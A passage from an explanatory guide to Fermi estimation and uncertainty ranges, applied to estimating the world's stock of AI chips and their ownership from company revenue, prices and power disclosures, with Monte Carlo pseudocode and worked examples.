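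If the ranges for the factors are too narrow, the range for the product will be too narrow as well. Suppose that the four ranges in the table contain the true value only half the time, as participants' intervals often do in experiments. A range given as a factor of 2 would then have to be widened to a factor of 5.4 to contain the true value 90% of the time, and the product would be known only to within a factor of about 28. Professional estimators are probably better calibrated than that, but the potential for such large errors is why realistic ranges matter more than the formula.

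### Put the research into the widest factor

The factor with a range of 3 supplies 64% of the variance in the example, so an analyst should spend the next month narrowing it. Reducing its range from 3 to 1.5 would lower *K* from 3.95 to 2.5, while finding the exact values of the two best-known factors would lower it only to 3.7. Well-documented factors are tempting to work on first because there are more documents to read about them.

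Working out which inputs matter most is called sensitivity analysis. For independent lognormal factors, the shares in the table are enough. In more complicated models, an analyst can fix one factor at its middle value, recalculate, and see how much the range of the result shrinks. Frey and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for deciding where to collect better data.

A rough range is good enough for the minor factors. For emission inventories, the European Environment Agency considers it probably sufficient to round the size of a range to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on. It cites an exercise in which changing one range over a factor of three made no significant difference to the total. A Fermi estimate has far fewer factors than an inventory has entries, so a single range can matter more. In our example, tripling the uncertainty of the best-known factor from 20% to 60% raises *K* only to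 4.2, but tripling that of the widest factor from 200% to 600% raises it to 8.3.

In a sum, the size of each part matters as well as its range. Suppose a country has 1 million chips from legal imports, known to within a factor of 1.1, and 50,000 from another source, known to within a factor of 3. The first range is about 190,000 chips wide and the second about 130,000, so better data on legal imports would do more to narrow the total.

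The most important factor can also depend on the question. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Google's TPUs, mainly to reflect a faster switch to newer generations. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5%, but their total computing capacity rose by 36%, so the mix of generations matters much more for estimating what Google can train than for counting its chips.

### The mean is higher than the median

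The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The mean is the probability-weighted average of all possible values. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is always higher than the median, because the truth is as likely to be above the median by a given multiple as below it by the same multiple, and the difference in chips is larger when it is above. If a stock estimated at 100,000 chips is equally likely to be 25,000 or 400,000, the mean of those two values is 212,500.

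The mean equals the median times *e* to the power σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For a 90% interval, σ is ln *K* ÷ 1.645.

| Known to within | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 |

The median is the most balanced single guess. The mean is better when costs or harms grow in proportion to the quantity, as when a grid planner wants to know the expected electricity demand, and when adding up many uncertain items. Suppose inspectors suspect 20 buildings, each with a median estimate of 5,000 chips, known to within a factor of 4. Adding the medians gives 100,000 chips, but the expected total is about 143,000, because a few buildings are likely to hold far more than 5,000.

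If a treaty forbids clusters above a certain size, inspectors need to know the probability that a site exceeds that limit, which neither the mean nor the median gives.

The mean is unreliable when the range is very wide. At a factor of 100, it is 50 times the median and depends almost entirely on the top end of the distribution, where the evidence is usually weakest. Capping the distribution at a physical limit, such as the number of chips ever made, may lower the mean a lot.

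### Monte Carlo simulation

A computer can combine the ranges by trial and error. It picks a random value for each factor, giving likely values a higher chance, and calculates the answer. After thousands of repetitions the answers form a distribution, from which the analyst can read off the median, the mean or any interval. For independent lognormal factors, the whole program is short:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
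    answer = 1
    for each factor:
        z = random number from a standard normal distribution
        value = median of the factor × k^(z / 1.645)
        answer = answer × value
    save answer

sort the saved answers
lower end of the 90% interval = 500th answer
median = midpoint of the 5,000th and 5,001st answers
upper end of the 90% interval = 9,500th answer
mean = sum of the answers / 10,000
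```

The standard normal distribution is the bell curve centred on zero, and 90% of its values lie between −1.645 and 1.645. Dividing by 1.645 therefore puts the value within a factor of *k* of the median 90% of the time.

With the four factors from the table, each with a median of 1, the program should return an interval of about 0.25 to 3.95, a median of 1 and a mean of 1.42. The ends of the interval will move by around 2% between runs. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its 90% intervals in a dataset that includes the supply of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. More draws would reduce this variation but wouldn't correct a badly chosen range for a factor.

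For a simple product, the simulation has no advantage over the formula, which takes a minute on a calculator. The simulation is useful when the model also contains sums, when a factor has an unusual shape or a hard limit, or when the analyst wants the probability of passing a threshold. It can also handle factors with correlated errors, according to the GHG Management Institute. Greenhouse accountants still use both methods, and *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025), a presentation from the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), describes them side by side.

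### What single best guesses hide

The Fermi paradox is the best-known example of how leaving out the ranges can mislead. In 1950 Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. People usually approach the question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle comes largely from using a single number for each factor.

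"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy model in which nine factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a Monte Carlo simulation draws each factor from its full range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

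The best guesses give the right average, because the mean number of civilisations is 100 in both versions. But they don't show how often several factors are low at once. The median in the second version is only about 9, and a small number of very crowded galaxies pull up the mean.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation itself. First they drew each factor at random from values other researchers had published, which gave a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance of an expected number below one. Then they used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, which gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of an expected number below one.

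Most of this comes from the share of planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues treat it as uncertain by about 200 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how likely the first steps from chemistry to life are. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that the expected number is below one is still 41%. A biologist who thinks that range is far too wide will reject much of the conclusion. The factor's lopsided distribution also gives the result a long lower tail that no single lognormal describes, so the simple formula would have failed and they needed a simulation.

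Factors for AI compute have much narrower ranges, but relying on best guesses alone still misses possibilities that matter. Suppose the four factors in our example give a central estimate of 100,000 hidden chips. There is about a 20% chance that the true number is above 200,000, but an official who sees only "100,000" cannot know that.

The ranges also show how much to revise each factor when new evidence contradicts the estimate. Sandberg and colleagues updated their model to account for our having seen no aliens. Depending on how they modelled that observation, the median for life beginning fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most a factor of about two. Likewise, if a reliable count finds 200,000 chips instead of the estimated 100,000, the analyst should raise the factor known to within 3 by about 56% and the factor known to within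 1.2 by only about 1%.

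## Factors that move together and factors without firm bounds

The rule for combining ranges assumes that the factors' errors are independent. In estimates of AI compute they often aren't, because several factors rely on the same few analysts, prices and growth assumptions. If an estimator overestimates the price of Nvidia's chips, every chip count that relies on that price will be too low, and the errors won't cancel out.

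### The formula with correlation

Correlation is the tendency of two factors to be wrong in the same direction or in opposite directions. Its usual measure, ρ (rho), runs from −1 to 1, and independent errors have a ρ of 0. For lognormal factors, the full rule is

(ln *K*)² = Σ (ln *k<sub>i</sub>*)² + 2 Σ *ρ<sub>ij</sub>* (ln *k<sub>i</sub>*)(ln *k<sub>j</sub>*)

The first sum is the rule for independent factors. The second sum has one term for each pair of factors, *i* and *j*.

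If five factors are each known to within a multiple of 3, the first sum is 5 × (ln 3)², or 6.03. Five factors make ten pairs, and at a correlation of 0.5 each pair adds 1.207. The total is 18.1 and its square root is 4.25, so the product of the factors is known to within a multiple of *e*^4.25, or about 70.

| Correlation between every pair | Product known to within | 90% interval around 100,000 chips |
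|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8,600 to 1.2 million |
| 0.2 | 27 | 3,700 to 2.7 million |
| 0.5 | 70 | 1,400 to 7 million |
| 1 | 243 | 410 to 24 million |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which an estimator could easily overlook, more than doubles the multiple. With two factors, the same correlation would raise the multiple only from 4.7 to 5.5, because two factors make only one pair. This is another reason to use few factors.

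### When correlation narrows the range

Dividing by a factor reverses the sign of its correlation terms, so errors in the same direction partly cancel in a ratio. Epoch AI uses press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and allows each figure to be wrong by about 20%. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, presumably because a mistake about what counts as compute spending would affect both years. On these figures, spending grew 2.7-fold. The uncertainty in that growth would be a factor of 1.29 if the errors were independent, but the correlation reduces it to 1.2.

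The same effect matters when comparing companies. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is clear which company has more chips. Suppose Nvidia has sold 10 million chips, known to within a factor of 1.3. Company A holds 20% of them and company B holds 16%, with each share known to within a factor of 1.05. The intervals are then 1.5 to 2.6 million chips for A and 1.2 to 2.1 million for B. Most of the uncertainty in both comes from Nvidia's total, which cancels out when A's holdings are divided by B's. A has between 1.17 and 1.34 times as many chips as B, so B is very unlikely to be ahead.

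Negative correlation between factors narrows the uncertainty in their sum or product. Nvidia has disclosed that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Suppose an analyst puts Microsoft's share at 20% and the other four companies' combined share at 33%, each give or take 4 points. If the errors were independent, the total would be 53%, give or take 5.7 points. But Nvidia's disclosure fixes the total to within perhaps a point, so if the analyst's figure for Microsoft is too high, the figure for the others must be too low. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses this constraint to reject a 15% share for Amazon or Google, which would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

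Sometimes even the sign of the correlation is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.7 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025. An error in estimating Google's total spending would push both figures in the same direction, but Google might also have bought fewer Nvidia chips because it had more TPUs. Epoch AI samples the two independently, which gives a total of 4.25 to 5.85 million. A correlation of 0.5 would widen this range to about 4.1 to 6.0 million, and one of −0.5 would narrow it to about 4.4 to 5.7 million. The difference is small enough that treating them as independent is a reasonable simplification.

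Timing errors also cancel. An analyst who assigns too many chips to the third quarter will usually assign too few to the fourth, so the annual total stays the same. This is one reason Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, such as memory and silicon wafers, recommends trusting its annual totals over its quarterly ones.

### Where the correlations come from

Many public estimates go back to the same few research firms. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales relies on SemiAnalysis for prices of H100s and GB200 racks, for Huawei's output in 2025, and for the cost and production timing of Amazon's Trainium2. It also lists a Financial Times report that H100s sold for $20,000 to $23,000, but the newspaper was quoting SemiAnalysis, so the report can't corroborate SemiAnalysis's figure of $24,000. An estimator can find such overlaps by tracing each number to its original source and recording that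 source beside the factor.

A shared source doesn't always mean a strong correlation, as a firm that overestimates Huawei's output may not tend to overestimate Nvidia's prices. It is more worrying that Epoch AI uses figures from Omdia, another research firm, to divide both Nvidia's and AMD's chips among their buyers. If Omdia tends to overestimate Meta's purchases, the estimates for both parts of Meta's fleet will be too large. Similarly, the power figures for OpenAI and Anthropic both come from OpenAI.

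Estimators can also use one of their own assumptions twice without noticing. Epoch AI estimates the price of the GB300, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, by adding a premium of 10 to 20% to the GB200's price, so the two prices have a correlation of about 0.94. If an analyst used these price ranges, held the chip counts fixed at Epoch AI's figures of 1.6 million GB200s and 940,000 GB300s, and drew the two prices independently, the chips' combined price would appear to be known to within a factor of 1.09. Correctly accounting for the correlation widens that to a factor of 1.13.

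A software error can have the same effect as a bad assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an error in its Nvidia code set 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. The simplest way to find shared assumptions is to change one input and see which factors move. For example, Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use, and applies the same range to OpenAI, Google and Meta, so changing it moves the estimates for all three. The delay was longer across the industry in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many GB200 installations.

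Correlation caused by growth is harder to spot because it comes from the market and doesn't show in the spreadsheet. If demand for smuggled chips rises, there may be more sellers and each may sell more, so an analyst who misses the growth will underestimate both factors. Growth can also produce errors that offset each other. Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures, so if chips take a quarter to start running, about 72% of them would have been running at the end of the year. If the fleet had only doubled, the share would have been 84%. An analyst who overestimates growth will overestimate the number of chips and underestimate the share in use. Analysts can recognise this kind of correlation by asking how each factor would change if the market had grown faster than assumed.

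Finally, an estimator's optimism or pessimism can affect every factor they have to guess. To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 20 to 60% of the computing capacity in Google's cloud business and 40 to 80% of the rest. Someone who overrates DeepMind's importance within Google would probably set both too high, so Epoch AI gives them a correlation of 0.5. This widens its range for DeepMind's overall share to 32–67%, compared with about 34–63% if the two were drawn independently.

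Recording whether each judgement call raised or lowered the result helps to detect this bias. Five unbiased calls would all go the same way only about one time in 16. It also helps to have a second person estimate some of the factors without seeing the first person's answers.

### A shared random shock

A simulation can include a common cause directly. For each repetition, it draws one random number that affects every factor, and then a separate number for each factor. If every pair has the same positive correlation, the earlier Monte Carlo program needs only a small change:

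```
shared = random number from a standard normal distribution
for each factor:
    own = another random number from a standard normal distribution
    z = √ρ × shared + √(1 − ρ) × own
    value = median of the factor × k^(z / 1.645)
```

With five factors known to within 3 and a ρ of 0.5, the program should return an interval of about 70 times either way.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling to China, needed such a shock because it treated 2024 and 2025 differently. It estimated black-market sales in 2024 with a single draw for the year, but used separate draws for the periods before, during and after the ban on H20 sales in 2025, to allow for unusually large sellers during the ban. High draws for one period often offset low draws for another, so adding the three independent draws made 2025 look more certain than 2024, although Epoch AI had less information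 about the number of sellers in 2025.

For example, suppose we know sales in each of three equal periods of a year to within a factor of 3. If we assume the errors are independent, we seem to know the annual total to within a factor of about 2. Splitting the year into twelve months with the same uncertainty would reduce that factor to 1.4, even though we had learned nothing new about the market.

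Epoch AI therefore multiplied sales in all three periods by the same random number, which is between 0.44 and 2.3 in 90% of draws. It chose this range so that the spread for 2025 would match the spread for 2024 on a logarithmic scale. The range isn't evidence of how closely sales in the three periods actually moved together.

The same estimate uses a second shared shock for the sellers. It follows the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in assuming with 95% confidence that a seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If the simulation drew a separate volume from this range for each of 75 sellers, we would know their average to within a factor of 1.3, but if it drew one volume for all of them, we would know the average only to within a factor of 5.5. Epoch AI considers the first result unrealistically narrow and the second too wide, so it gives the sellers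 a shared shock and also varies each one individually.

The strength of a correlation is usually a guess, so an estimator should run the model with several values. If the conclusion is the same with correlations of 0 and 0.5, the choice hardly matters. If it differs, the estimator should report both results.

### Dividing by a small share

Some factors are hard to bound at all. The most troublesome are small shares that the estimator has to divide by, such as the detection rate, which is the share of a concealed activity that has become publicly known. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 100,000 divided by the detection rate.

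| Detection rate | Multiply the known chips by | Total chips |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 125,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 200,000 |
| 25% | 4 | 400,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 million |
| 5% | 20 | 2 million |

Lowering the rate from 80% to 75% adds only about 8,000 chips to the estimate, but lowering it from 10% to 5% adds a million. The estimate therefore varies most among low rates, which are also the ones investigators are least able to tell apart.

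The lower limit for the detection rate deserves more attention than the upper limit because the multiplier is one divided by the rate. Epoch AI gives its 90% interval for the rate as 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. The median of about 25% fits the second range better if the distribution is lognormal, since the geometric mean of 10 and 60% is 24.5%. Using 60% instead of 80% only raises the lower multiplier from 1.25 to 1.67, whereas reducing the 10% limit to 5% would double the upper multiplier from 10 to 20.

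Dividing by a large share is safer, but the result still depends on the guessed share. To estimate the number of Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI started with about 1 million at two Amazon sites. It assumed that these were 70 to 85% of the Trainium2s used by Anthropic, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. This gave a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. For Amazon's own count of 1.4 million to fit, the product of the two shares would have to be about 74%, close to the 76.5% maximum that the assumed ranges allow. Either both guesses were too low or the two sites had fewer chips than Epoch AI assumed.

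### Limits and scenarios

The average can also be badly misleading when the lower limit is vague. Suppose an analyst assumes the detection rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50%. The median multiplier is 4, but the mean is infinite because rates very close to zero give enormous multipliers. A simulation would still produce an average, but it would depend on the smallest rate drawn.

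Truncation means removing the values that lie beyond a limit. If the analyst truncates the detection rate at 1%, the mean multiplier becomes 8. Truncating it at 0.1% raises the mean to about 12.5, while the median stays close to 4. If the limit is arbitrary, the mean therefore still depends on a guess.

Independent evidence gives a more useful limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and its ownership data places only about a quarter of Nvidia's compute outside the largest known owners. If smugglers had taken that entire quarter, they would have taken about 3.3 million H100e. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100e, so if they are accurate, the detection rate must be at least about 9%. If half of those chips never reached China, the minimum falls to about 4.5%. The 3.3 million figure is a generous upper limit because the remaining quarter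 also includes many ordinary cloud companies, but it still rules out a detection rate of 1%.

Separate scenarios are clearer than one range when the uncertainty is about which of two statements is true. Epoch AI notes that if OpenAI's ambiguous 1.9 GW refers to whole facilities, the total is just over 1 million H100e. That is below its combined 90% interval, which starts at 1.25 million, because Epoch AI considers this reading unlikely. Someone who sees only the interval won't know that the low figure depends on a specific question that OpenAI could easily answer.

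### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

When nobody can justify a particular correlation between factors, an estimator can calculate limits on the result that hold whatever the correlation is. This technique is part of probability bounds analysis, which the risk analyst Scott Ferson and co-authors did much to develop.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has more than 50 hidden data centres, and a 10% chance that they hold more than 2,000 chips each on average. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If they always occur together, it is 10%, and if they never do, it is zero. If we know nothing about how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

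We can also put an upper bound on the chance that the country has more than 100,000 hidden chips. That would require more than 50 data centres, more than 2,000 chips in each, or both, so the probability is at most 10% + 10%, or 20%. An official who would accept a 20% risk does not need to know the correlation.

These guarantees weaken as the number of factors grows. With the five factors from the first table, multiplying all the extremes gives a range that extends by a factor of 243 in either direction. Each 90% interval has a 10% chance of missing the true value, and in the worst case the misses never coincide, so the product is guaranteed only a 50% chance of being in the range. Guaranteeing 90% would require a 98% interval for each factor. For lognormal factors, the product's range would then extend by a factor of about 2,400 in either direction, which is too wide to be useful for almost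 any decision.

Probability bounds analysis can also avoid assuming a shape for a distribution. It sets lower and upper limits on the chance that a quantity falls below each possible value. Suppose we know only that the detection rate is between 5 and 80%, with a median of 25%. If there are 100,000 known chips, the total exceeds a million only if the rate is below 10%, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 50%. A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 10 to 60% would put that chance at 5%, but most of this precision comes from the choice of curve.

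### Is an interval around a guess false precision?

A critic may well object that a formal interval makes a guess look like a measurement, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs. That estimate is 996,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million. The most important factor in it is the lab's share of Meta's computing capacity, and Epoch AI itself calls its range for that share, 33 to 80%, "vibe-sy". Officials who repeat the interval are likely to leave out that it depends on this guess.

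The usual reply is that others can check an explicit guess and replace it. A critic who thinks the lab gets only a third of Meta's capacity can put that number into the model and get about 660,000 H100e. Publishing the factors also shows which guesses have little effect on the estimate. When Epoch AI raised the assumed Trainium2 share of Anthropic's fleet from 20% to 80%, its central estimate fell by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. An official who refuses to put a number on a doubtful factor still has to act on some belief about it, and nobody else can check that belief.

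The reply is a good argument for publishing the guess, but it doesn't justify calling the result a 90% interval, because nobody can check such intervals against the truth the way weather forecasters check theirs. Three significant figures are also hard to defend when one factor could be wrong by half. It would be more honest to say that Meta's lab had about 1 million H100e, that it could have had anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 million, and that the estimate depends mainly on a guess about how Meta divides its chips.

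## Counting the world's AI chips and who uses them

Nobody can count the world's AI chips directly, but most of the money spent on them passes through the accounts of a few listed companies, and dividing that money by the price per chip gives an estimate of their number. This method works best for Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because most of the evidence is about electricity and cloud bills, and some of the largest users are divisions of bigger companies.

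### Nvidia's revenue divided by price

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales separately for each type of chip:

number of chips = computing revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115.3 billion in the company's 2025 fiscal year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Of that, $102.3 billion came from computing and the rest from networking equipment. A little of the computing revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99% of it as hardware. Using the midpoint of 97%, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion.

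Nvidia's executives give clues about how revenue splits between chips when they present quarterly results. The H20 brought in about 13% of revenue, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter of large-scale sales. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory. Chip prices come from press reports and analysts.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price (range) | Chips | H100e |
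|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 ($25,000–32,000) | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 ($10,000–15,000) | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 ($33,000–42,000) | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | 3.6 million |

This simplified model comes close to the full one. Epoch AI's published quarterly figures for calendar year 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.96 million H20s and 0.20 million Blackwells. The Blackwell figure is lower than the simplified model's mainly because Nvidia's fiscal year also includes January 2025.

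The price is the least reliable factor. The same revenue would mean 3.0 million H100s and H200s at $25,000 each, or 2.35 million at $32,000. Prices also change over time. Epoch AI uses $27,000 to $35,000 for these two chips in 2023, when they were scarce, and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips alone. Dividing all the revenue by the price of a bare chip would therefore overestimate the number of chips. But other companies assemble most of the servers. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would make the extra parts less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to cover this.

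The mix of chips also matters for measuring compute. In the table, Blackwell accounts for 11% of the revenue but 21% of the computing capacity, while the H20 accounts for 13% of the revenue and about 4% of the capacity.

### How well the model matches Nvidia's count

Epoch AI's model can be checked against Nvidia's disclosure of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. An analyst who forgot that Jensen Huang's "6 million" Blackwells counted each chip twice would have overestimated the world's total by about 7.6 million H100 equivalents, or roughly half of the actual total at the time.

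The model has too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, so it may assign too much revenue to the older generation. That would explain only about half of the 460,000-Blackwell shortfall, because the 300,000 surplus Hoppers account for about $8.4 billion, enough to buy some 225,000 Blackwells. Rounding can't explain the rest, because Huang counts each chip as two, so 2.5 million chips would have been 5 million in his figures. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes.

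Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI settled on higher prices, partly because of Huang's count, so the close match for Hopper is weak evidence that the model works. The model's Blackwell figure was 15% too low, and it is a better test because Epoch AI left that discrepancy unresolved.

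The errors partly offset each other in the total. If every Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, the model gives 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's figures give 11.6 million, a difference of about 7%. That is very good for a Fermi estimate, although Nvidia is the easiest company to estimate.

### Google, Amazon and the other makers

The estimate for Google starts with Broadcom, the chip designer through which it buys its TPUs, because Google does not sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs. Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and has said that custom AI processors make up about 65% of it, or $13 billion. Google probably accounts for around 90% of that, which puts its TPU spending at about $12 billion. Applying the roughly 75% growth in Google's capital spending that year to its estimated 2024 TPU spending gives a similar figure of $12 billion to $13 billion.

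The price is harder to estimate because a chip with only one direct buyer has no market price. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, plus Broadcom's profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a profit margin of 50% and for about $2,860 at 65%. Epoch AI considers both margins plausible. It estimates a price of $9,800 to $14,700 for the TPUv7, the newest chip in the model. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, below that range.

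Analysts also have to divide Google's spending among several generations of TPU, and Google provides little evidence of the split. By Epoch AI's figures, $1 billion would buy about 370,000 of the older TPUv5e, equal to 74,000 H100e, or 244,000 of the newer TPUv6e, equal to 226,000 H100e. An analyst who knew exactly how much Google spent but misjudged when it switched from one to the other could be wrong about its new compute by a factor of three.

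About a week before Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", Epoch AI was still "relatively confident" that more than 2 million had shipped. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon gave the figure in February rather than at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests allowing for an error of about 10% in Amazon's count. It has no model for the newer Trainium3, and its estimate of how many older Amazon chips were made in 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. Those older chips are slow, so even a million of them would provide only about 20% of the computing capacity of Amazon's custom chips.

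Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by combining the counts of outside analysts, who disagree with one another, so its estimate can't be much better than theirs. AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI has to guess how much comes from each.

These weaker estimates add less error to the total because Nvidia's share is so large. Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller chip lines, such as those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and believes together they make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

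### The world total and how fast it grows

A dataset published on 8 January 2026 put the total across chipmakers at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total was 20.2 million by 31 March, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) also put it at around 20 million in May.

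We can estimate growth since then from sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chipmakers sold a little over 10 million H100e in 2025. If sales kept growing at this rate, they would have added about 12 million H100e between April and September 2026, bringing the total to about 32 million.

Shipments of Google's TPUs provide a rough check on this extrapolation. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would be about 30% of the 6.8 million H100e that the growth rate implies for the quarter. TPUs made up about 28% of the capacity sold in 2025, so the extrapolated figure looks plausible.

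Published growth rates vary because some describe the total stock of AI chips and others describe sales. Epoch AI says that the stock has grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022, and that quarterly sales grew by roughly 6 times in 2023 and 2.5 times a year since. The stock's growth rate will gradually approach that of sales. Sales growth shows signs of slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

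In a stock of chips that grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the capacity is less than a year old and only about 6% is more than three years old, so leaving out retired chips makes little difference for now.

H100e also understates how quickly the capacity to run AI agents is growing. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

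### Checking the total against electricity

Published figures for the power that AI chips need differ by a factor of two or three, mostly because they cover different equipment. The figure of just over 10 GW that accompanied the January total is for the chips alone. Epoch AI also estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including servers, networking and cooling. It accounts for this other equipment by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, so the chips alone make up 12 GW of the total.

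Readers can rebuild the multiplier from the assumptions in Epoch AI's database of data centres, which include a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

| Power per chip | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.70 kW | 1.20 kW |
| With server and other computing equipment | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Whole facility | 1.74–2.03 kW | 2.51–2.93 kW |
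| Whole facility ÷ chip alone | 2.5–2.9 | 2.1–2.4 |

A multiplier of 2.5 is a little high for Blackwell and a little low for the H100, so it is reasonable for a mix of the two. The full range of 2.1 to 2.9 would give 25 to 35 GW.

The 30 GW figure makes a large error in the chip count easier to spot, though it can't confirm the count by itself because it is calculated from it. If the true stock were a tenth of the estimate, all the world's AI chips would need only 3 GW, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a reported 3.3 GW at the end of 2025. If the stock were ten times the estimate, the chips would need 300 GW, almost ten times the peak demand of New York State, and electricity companies would surely have noticed. An error of 50% would be much harder to detect.

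Electricity use is well below 30 GW because some of the chips are not yet installed and, as Epoch AI reports, large AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. If three quarters of the chips were installed, average use at the end of 2025 would have been about 14 to 18 GW. This average is the figure to use for estimating annual electricity use, but grid planners need the capacity figure because they have to meet peak demand.

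### From owners to users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most leading AI developers either rent computing power from these companies or are divisions of them, so a list of owners gives little information about who can train or run the most capable models.

A data centre's owner can also use it at first and later rent it to another company. The AI developer xAI built Colossus 1 in Tennessee for its own models. SpaceX later acquired xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, a competing developer, along with part of the neighbouring Colossus 2.

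### Turning OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI's disclosures of its power capacity are the best evidence on any developer's compute. To estimate compute from them, Epoch AI takes the power OpenAI added each year and assumes it went to different Nvidia chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time, after a delay for installation. This is reasonable because OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips and generally rents them on long contracts, so it keeps older chips as new ones arrive.

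| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 1.94 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 1.55 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | 1.09 kW |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its compute grew about 17-fold because newer chips are more efficient. Including the server and other computing equipment, an A100, the generation before the H100, needs about 2.9 kW per H100e, an H100 needs 1.45 kW, and a GB200 needs about 0.83 kW. The capacity OpenAI added in 2024 used 1.41 kW per H100e, close to the H100 figure. The 2025 additions used 0.96 kW, which suggests a mix of Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and Blackwell chips (the GB200's). An analyst who applied the 2023 ratio of power to compute to 2025 would have estimated only 980,000 H100e.

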